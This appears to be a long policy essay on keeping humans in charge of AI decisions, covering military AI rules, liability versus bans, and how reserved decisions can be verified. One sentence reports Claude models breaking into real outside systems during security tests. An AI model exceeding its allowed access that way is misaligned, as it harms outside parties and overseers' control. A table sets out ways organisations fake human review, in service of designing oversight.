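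Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused. It had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it declined on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

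President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using them, and Hegseth had barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying these actions "slim". It set the designation aside on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a designation under a separate 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

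The government has a strong case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a vital tool. Elected officials also have a better claim than a company to set limits on war, and a company can loosen its limits whenever it likes, as Anthropic had partly done. These points support letting the government set the limit, but they don't show that the government's own limit will hold, and that limit was the next to change.

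A limit in one company's contract restrains a customer only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere, so competition between suppliers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. According to Responsible Statecraft, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes.

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which applied the principle more widely. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

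The same order gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, accountability at every level of command, and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The yearly reviews could tighten the directive as easily as loosen it, but they give those who want a looser rule a new chance each time. Each small revision will probably start from the previous year's text.

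A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, who feared a rushed rewrite, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, protect civilians and stop enemies from manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and urged Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public.

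The Senate Armed Services Committee had already taken up the idea in its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which also contains the ban on AI launch decisions. As Liang describes it, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it needs:

- operators who can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets
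- a central store of reports on failures and near misses

The last two would do the most to limit erosion because they would leave evidence of gradual change. The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could not abolish it alone. But according to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft does not specify how much judgment is enough or directly address the existing waiver. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for each use of force.

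Whether these provisions survive depends on the text the two chambers negotiate. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, describes the act as "almost done". Slotkin had expected her bill's language to be in the Senate draft, and took that as a sign that both parties wanted some limits. Either house can still drop the weapons provisions to get the rest of the act passed.

### Reliance too deep to undo

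Once an organisation has built its work around a system, the system becomes hard to ban. Staff who did the job by hand move on, other software comes to depend on the system, and the volume of work grows beyond what people could handle. Officials who discover a breach of the ban then have to either tolerate it or stop the work. Google's data centre operators took an early step towards this dependence when they asked for the cooling system to act without them.

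The order to remove Claude is a partial test of how hard it is to take work back from AI. The department considered the product a danger but still allowed up to 180 days to remove it. Trump's June order likewise lets agencies keep a forbidden supplier for up to a year if national security requires it. These deadlines show that changing suppliers is slow, even though other companies were ready to replace Anthropic. Returning the work to people would probably take longer, and no military has tried it.

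Reliance on AI seems likely to deepen. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare in October, and that a memo in December set deadlines for setting it up. A command trains people, writes doctrine and defends its budget, all of which make a technology harder to give up. The Senate draft includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton to study whether AI is weakening essential military skills, which would provide evidence on a question now answered mostly by inference.

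| Mechanism | Documented elsewhere | Evidence for Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a decision support | Yes: Uber's account closures | The definitions permit it; no public case |
| Moving the choice upstream | Yes: SCHUFA's credit scores | Targeting software exists; its influence on officers is unclear |
| Routine exceptions | Yes: shuttle launches, single-pilot jets | A wider exemption in 2023; number of waivers not public |
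| More cases than people | Partly: Cigna and Israel dispute the reports | Budget requests point that way |
| Rivals' speed | Governments and companies cite it | Officials give it as a reason; the effect is a forecast |
| Rewriting the rule | Yes: Britain's data law | Rewrite ordered; result not public |
| Reliance too deep to undo | Little direct evidence | Conjecture, with slow removal of one supplier |

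### Lines that held, and authority that people took back

Some limits have lasted for decades, so erosion is not inevitable. No government is known to have let a machine decide alone to launch nuclear weapons, though outsiders cannot inspect the command systems. Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter when their engineers considered one. This limit may have lasted partly because launch decisions do not come up day to day, so nobody has a routine motive to loosen it.

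A 1978 French act barred judges from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. It also covered public agencies, but forbade them only from making decisions with such a profile as the "sole" basis. The rule for judges still stands after 48 years, whereas in 2018 parliament let agencies fully automate individual decisions under certain conditions. The stricter wording has lasted longer, perhaps because "sole" invites exceptions. But agencies also handle far more cases than courts, which may explain the difference equally well.

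Many airliners had a third crew member, the flight engineer, until new cockpits made the job unnecessary. In 1981 an American presidential task force examined the evidence and concluded that two-pilot crews could be safe. The number has stayed at two since then, partly because anyone can count the pilots and because their unions defend the rule. Erosion is a poor description of the loss of the third seat, since a public body weighed the evidence first.

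People have also taken authority back from machines. Michigan stopped letting its computer make fraud findings on its own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

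Most of these reversals followed visible harm to identifiable people. Waiting for such harm is a poor safeguard against catastrophe, because the first failure may be the one the rule was meant to prevent. Inspections may offer another route. The FAA withdrew its single-pilot exemption after finding falsified training records, which it could find because it had the right to inspect the companies that kept them.

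## Would liability keep humans in charge better than a ban?

Inspecting every firm that has promised to keep a person in charge is expensive. A legislature could instead make firms liable for the harm their systems cause, which means they must compensate the people harmed, and let them decide how many human decision-makers to keep. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would keep a person wherever that person prevented harm that would cost the firm more than employing them, and nobody would have to list the decisions reserved for humans.

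### Four questions from economics

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety regulation, which tells firms what to do before any harm occurs. A ban on delegation is regulation in this sense. Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. Applied to AI decisions, his four factors look roughly like this:

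| Question | Favours liability | Favours a ban or other regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The firm knows its own equipment and cases best | An authority can see a fault that many firms share |
| Can the injurer pay? | The harm is smaller than the firm's assets | The harm could bankrupt the firm many times over |
| Will victims sue? | They know who harmed them, and how | The harm is scattered, delayed or hard to trace |
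| What does it cost to run? | Courts act only after harm, so most firms need no attention | Checking is cheap, as when an inspector counts pilots |

Shavell concluded that societies already choose fairly sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

### A $10 billion disaster and a $500 million firm

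Suppose a company stores gas near a city and uses AI to run the site. It pays $2 million a year for staff who must approve opening certain valves. The staff reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The expected harm is $10 million a year without the staff (0.001 × $10 billion) and $1 million with them. Keeping them therefore reduces expected harm by $9 million a year, which leaves a net benefit to society of $7 million after their wages.

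The company's calculation is different because it cannot lose more than its $500 million in assets, which makes it what economists call "judgment-proof". Its expected damages are $0.5 million a year without the staff and $0.05 million with them. Keeping them saves the company $0.45 million and costs it $2 million, so it lets them go. It may do this even if its managers are decent people who trust their software.

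Keeping the staff saves the firm money only if it has at least $2.2 billion to lose. Even a firm with $10 billion would drop them if victims had a 20% chance of winning, because the saving from keeping them would fall to $1.8 million, less than they cost. Firms can also limit how much they have to lose. Shipowners have long put each vessel into a separate company, and an AI operator could do the same with each site.

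Managers may also misjudge the risk. If they believed that the AI alone would cause a disaster once in 10,000 years, and that staff would cut this to once in 100,000 years, the staff would be worth only $0.9 million to them even under full liability. At the true rate, a manager who stays seven years has about a 99.3% chance of seeing no disaster, so experience will rarely correct the belief.

### Insurance, punitive damages and fines

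A legislature could require the company to insure the other $9.5 billion. An insurer that charged the expected cost would set the premium at $9.5 million a year without the staff and $0.95 million with them. The company would then keep the staff, and victims could collect from the insurer. Cover of about $1.7 billion would be enough to change the company's decision.

The premium has this effect only if the insurer can tell whether the staff really check anything. If it charges every site the same, the company again saves just $0.45 million by keeping the staff. Insurers have a reason to inspect, but little evidence to use when pricing a disaster that has never happened.

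Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, can make up for injurers who escape liability. If only one victim in four wins in court, damages of four times the harm restore the full incentive to take care. They cannot help after the gas disaster, because the company has already lost everything it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make AI companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk the company took.

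Suppose the gas site has a $1 million accident in 2% of years without the staff and in 0.2% of years with them. An award of about $86 million would be enough to make the company keep the staff, and the company could pay it. But in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, though it has also let juries consider harm that could have happened but didn't. Weil's approach would probably need a change in the law.

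A ban changes the company's calculation differently, because it fines the company for missing staff rather than for a disaster. The company can therefore afford the fine. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of catching a site without its required staff, and the fine is $20 million, the expected fine is $2 million a year.

| Rule | Yearly saving from keeping the staff | Enough to cover their $2 million cost? |
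|---|---|---|
| Liability, $500 million firm | $0.45 million | No |
| Liability, $10 billion firm, every suit succeeds | $9 million | Yes |
| Liability, $10 billion firm, one suit in five succeeds | $1.8 million | No |
| $500 million firm, insured for the rest, premium follows the risk | $9 million | Yes |
| $500 million firm, insured for the rest, same premium for all | $0.45 million | No |
| $500 million firm, $100 million award after a lesser accident | $2.25 million | Yes |
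| $500 million firm, ban with a $20 million fine | $2.45 million | Yes |

Bans have a weakness that the last row leaves out. The company could hire one person for $100,000 a year to click "approve" all day, and an inspector who only checked for a human would find nothing wrong. Under full liability, the company would gain nothing from this, because a person who checks nothing prevents no accidents and so does not reduce the damages it pays.

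Full liability also handles gradual cuts to human review better than a ban does. Suppose the company cuts its review in ten stages, each of which saves $0.2 million and adds $0.9 million of expected harm. An inspector might not call any single stage a breach. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would not make even the first cut, because the added expected harm would exceed the savings. The $500 million company would bear only $45,000 of the added harm at each stage, so it would make all ten cuts. Liability therefore helps prevent gradual cuts when the firm can pay for the harm and can tell that the risk is rising. NASA's engineers had every reason to care about the risk, but they could not tell that it was rising.

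### Small harms with a known cause

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a trip to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission".

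If he had accepted it, a company could have avoided responsibility for a task by giving the task to software. The decision lets the airline use a chatbot, hire people or do both, which is sensible because the airline knows better than any regulator how often its chatbot misleads customers and what a human check would cost.

The ruling is a limited guide to AI law. Sookman (2024) notes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The tribunal also applied the law of negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Another company might avoid liability by showing that it had trained and tested its system properly, or by pointing to a disclaimer in its terms of service.

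Even here the incentive depends on how many people claim. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, and each loses C$650. If all of them claimed, the airline would owe C$650,000, so it would be worth paying C$200,000 for staff to check the chatbot's refund promises. If only 5% claimed, it would owe C$32,500, and the staff would cost more than they saved. The time involved may deter customers, since Moffatt pursued his claim for more than a year.

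### Job applicants against Workday

Group lawsuits are one answer to that problem, and *Mobley v. Workday* is a test of whether they work for AI. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

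American employment law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. In 2024 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let a lawsuit against Workday proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Lin described the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and that she found nothing in the anti-discrimination laws that distinguishes delegating to a machine from delegating to a person. Chang would hold a supplier liable if its software weighs candidates, but not if it only stores their applications.

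Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide age claim in May 2025. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims that the software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked her to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that nothing shows the software scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined. Workday adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the disputed features. That is weak evidence that the features did nothing, since most applications to any employer end that way. Lin will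 hear the arguments in March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues, as SCHUFA did in Germany, that it only provides information and its customers make the decisions. If this defence works, liability will encourage firms to keep a human in the process as legal cover, much as a ban encourages nominal review. Claims Journal reports that, according to experts, there are few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI and because suing over new technology is difficult.

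### Europe, Britain and the draft American law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises its product liability law, counts software as a product, including AI. The EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date a day earlier, so the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. A maker also remains fully liable to the victim when somebody else's mistake contributed to the damage. If a doctor approved a faulty AI recommendation, that approval would therefore not protect the company that built the AI.

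The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped OQ when she was refused a loan. Businesses cannot use it to claim for a flooded factory. It also applies only to products on the market or in service. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Someone harmed by a model still in testing might have to rely on ordinary national law.

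The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier for people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Calls for a replacement have since grown, partly because of incidents with AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back.

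Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets cars drive themselves and shifts responsibility for their driving to a company. The company must obtain authorisation for the car, and it can be fined or lose that authorisation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so within a set time. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

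Members of the US Congress from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would impose civil penalties on developers, let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency, and leave states free to pass stronger laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could then no longer defend itself by arguing that nobody had told the model to attack anyone.

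Other proposals would also expand liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. None of these proposals is law.

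### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human near an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators after a valve stuck open, although a light on the control panel showed only that the system had told the valve to close.

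A later case shows how blame can be divided between a company and its operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The sole operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

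A rule that reserves a decision for humans can create such a zone, because it guarantees that a named person is involved in the decision. Suppose an AI recommends the wrong dose, and a hospital doctor with 48 seconds for each case approves it. The AI's maker points out that it sold only decision support, and the hospital points to the doctor's signature. American law already has a similar doctrine for medicines. A manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient separately, which is reasonable when the doctor has time to use the warning.

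Supporters of human decisions reply that a named person takes more care, and there is evidence for this. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight-simulator study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, but those held accountable for other things, such as speed, did not improve. A clerk whose manager counts only finished cases is in a similar position to the second group.

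The participants in that experiment had working gauges and could act on what they saw. Blame can do little when a person lacks either. It may still work well on the manager who sets the workload and buys the software. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important area. After a botched computer migration at the bank TSB locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly. A law on reserved decisions could likewise require organizations to name the executive who decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

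### Using both

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators don't know each firm's risk, so a single standard is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability fails when firms can't pay or victims don't sue. With both in place, the regulator can set a moderate minimum, and liability gives firms with unusually high risks a reason to exceed it. Firms that can't pay for the harm they could cause would not exceed it, so the minimum has to be strictest where firms have the fewest assets relative to that harm.

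The United States has combined licensing with liability in nuclear power for decades. Regulators license the control-room operators, and the law requires each plant to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all plant owners must share the cost, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays beyond that, so part of the risk remains with the public.

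It is harder to settle whether obeying a rule should protect a firm from lawsuits. Firms want that protection so they know when they have done enough. But it would also make review in name only more valuable to them, since one signature would satisfy both the inspector and the court. A better arrangement would treat a breach of the rule as evidence of fault without treating compliance as proof of care. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for governing the most capable AI, argues that liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", would give the other duties consequences. It adds that the blueprint states this principle without a workable standard. The Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* uses both tools, combining a duty of care for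 AI firms with power to block unsafe models. However, it would override state AI laws, which could remove some of the routes by which victims now sue.

### Governments and armies

Liability deters a state much less than it deters a company. A government pays claims from taxes, as Australia did for Robodebt, so a payment does not threaten the officials who chose the system as it would a company's owners. Governments also decide when people may sue them. American law allows claims for federal employees' negligence, but not for policy choices within an official's discretion or for combat in wartime. A 1988 Supreme Court decision generally protects military suppliers from design claims if they built equipment to the government's precise specifications and warned it of the dangers they knew about.

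In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them. Eight years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The money came from the Treasury's general fund for judgments and settlements against the government, so the payment gave the Navy little financial reason to change how crews read their displays.

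Criminal law is a poor substitute for a ban. Commanders can be guilty of war crimes if they should have known that their subordinates were committing them and failed to act. When software picks the wrong target, there may be no subordinate who committed a crime, and so no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

After a nuclear launch, there might be no court left to hear a claim. The prospect of paying damages would not deter a leader from letting a machine judge whether an alarm is real, so any limit on that decision has to work beforehand, through law, agreements between states and locks that a machine cannot open.

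## Can anyone check that a ban is being kept?

An inspector can test a physical lock, which is another advantage it has over a written rule. For example, the inspector can use the AI's own login to try to open a dam's gates and see whether the controls block the attempt. No such test shows whether the engineer who approves an opening has thought about it, so the inspector has to infer that from records, statistics and staged cases. The checks below are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to fake.

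| Check | What it can establish | How an organisation could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no permission or connection to act | It cannot carry out the decision by that route | Leave another route open, or restore the permission later |
| Physical switch or key | The action needs a person's hand | Tell staff to turn the key whenever the system asks |
| Signed records | Whose login approved what, and when | Share logins, or approve without reading |
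| Time per case and rate of disagreement | Whether a careful review was possible | Leave files open, or order a few token refusals |
| Planted wrong cases | How often reviewers catch errors | Warn the reviewers |
| Confidential interviews | Targets, pressure and shortcuts | Coach or intimidate staff |
| Self-declaration | What the organisation is willing to sign | Write something vague or false |

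The strongest form of the first check is a one-way link. The plant's network has only a light transmitter and the AI's network has only a receiver, so data can leave the plant but no command can return. An inspector can confirm this by examining the equipment. But the link closes only one route, and the plant may have others, such as a forgotten maintenance connection. Software permissions can change an hour after the inspector leaves, so the history of changes matters as much as the current setting. Permissions are also harder to trace when several AI agents pass work to one another. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards for such groups are still being researched, while some of their other principles already have shared tools.

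Signed records can be made very hard to alter by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. But even a perfect record shows only that someone used a particular login at a particular time. A review time of 1.2 seconds rules out a careful review, but a time of 20 minutes doesn't confirm one, because the file may have been left open while the reviewer did something else.

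As AI improves, disagreement rates become less useful for telling whether reviewers are checking its decisions. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of its errors should override about ten decisions in 1,000. The chance of overriding none is about 1 in 23,000, so a record of complete agreement would be strong evidence that nobody was checking. If the system is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the same reviewer has a 61% chance of overriding none, so complete agreement would be only weak evidence.

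Planted errors avoid this problem. An inspector could plant 20 wrong recommendations and require a reviewer to catch at least 15. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would pass about 99% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 2% of the time. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from similar tests of airport security, in which American undercover investigators had carried banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' ordinary records would not have revealed this, because they include only the items that screeners noticed.

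Running staged cases on a live system can be dangerous. In November 1979 a training tape got into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm of a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape reproduces what the sensors would show in a real attack. Tests of warning crews therefore need a separate copy of the system.

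Interviews are easier to distort than any of these records, but they can uncover things that no log contains, such as a manager's goal for how often staff agree with the software. The claim that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target came from the officers themselves.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

A rule's wording also affects how easily anyone can check it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked why enemies sometimes respect limits they have never negotiated. One of his examples was poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Each of those limits raises questions about how much, where and when, which enemies cannot settle without talking, while the rule "no gas" avoids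 them. Schelling argued that a limit is more likely to hold if it is simple and conspicuous, and if crossing it is a difference in kind rather than degree.

Nuclear testing provides a comparison. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The ban largely held, and other countries could detect a breach from the fallout. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. For much of the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The dispute eased only after each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988. A ban on activity above a threshold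 can work, but only if both sides trust the way it is measured.

A ban on AI launch decisions is simple enough to pass most of Schelling's test. Biden and Xi agreed on it in 2024 despite the deep mistrust that Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes. But a violation would not be conspicuous. Soldiers notice a gas attack, whereas a country under nuclear attack could not tell whether a person or a computer had ordered it.

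The line probably holds instead because leaders do not want to cross it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand over consequential decisions, and notes that China's rules give launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise observes that governments have found it easy to disavow an AI launch decision, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. A promise that leaders already want to keep needs little checking, but it also provides little reassurance about warning and planning, where they have strong reasons to want AI.

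The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does poorly on every part of the test. Human judgment is a matter of degree, and rivals cannot observe it. Herbert Lin, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, nonetheless thinks such phrases improve on a plain promise of human control, because they focus attention on what the person actually does. A leader who sees only an AI's recommendation would still satisfy the plain promise.

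Lin is right about the gap, but a vague word does not close it. A rule could instead require a step that can be recorded, such as having two officers examine the satellite and radar data on separate displays before anyone briefs the president. Domestic inspectors could check whether this was done, though a foreign government could not.

### Why rivals cannot inspect each other's software

Cold War agreements mostly limited things that satellites could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Lin points out that AI development happens indoors and that civilian companies lead much of it. Inspectors would need to see the code running on each computer, and a determined state could disguise what that code was for. He concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Even complete access might not be enough, because a trained model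 is a vast set of numbers that people cannot read as rules, and its owner could replace it after the inspection.

Secrecy also makes a ban harder to check. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal how to attack. This risk is especially high for nuclear command, because knowing how an enemy's orders travel would help a country block them. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on selected missiles. A government could similarly show inspectors its launch keys, but they could not confirm that turning the keys was the only way to launch.

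For the self-imposed limits that he prefers, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can compare the output with a known truth.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- A separate safeguard can prevent the worst result.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions, while choosing targets during an attack meets few. A country's own auditors could test several of them, for instance by switching the AI off.

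### Talking instead of inspecting

Confidence-building measures do not require states to inspect each other's computers. The Stockholm institute SIPRI suggests that states declare how they use AI in their nuclear forces and set up hotlines for AI incidents, modelled on the one that has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. It also points to US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). These governed conduct that the other side could see, such as how warships manoeuvre near one another. States could similarly agree to keep autonomous vessels away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and could notice a vessel coming too close without knowing what software it was running.

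Perry World House adds that some standards and tests for commercial AI are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. It also doubts that new technology would quickly make such an agreement outdated, because armed forces take years to adopt new tools.

As Lonergan argues, the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are measures of this kind, not arms control. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". That is sensible, but neither side can check whether the other's explanation of an incident is true. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends moving the nuclear discussions to working level, where experts could decide what implementation means in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly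 calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

Even the vocabulary is unsettled. American and Chinese experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met unofficially since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they chose to write separate American and Chinese glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), they had not finished a joint glossary by October 2025, and the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese experts had begun to define.

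Two participants in those meetings, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

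These lines cover more than the 2024 statement does. A victim could at least detect an attack on its command network, but it could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack or software had malfunctioned. Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The existing hotline gives reason for doubt, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Automated cyberattacks could escalate within minutes, so a hotline would help only if officials on duty were allowed to say "we are looking into it" without waiting for their leaders. Neither government has publicly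 endorsed the proposals.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

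- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

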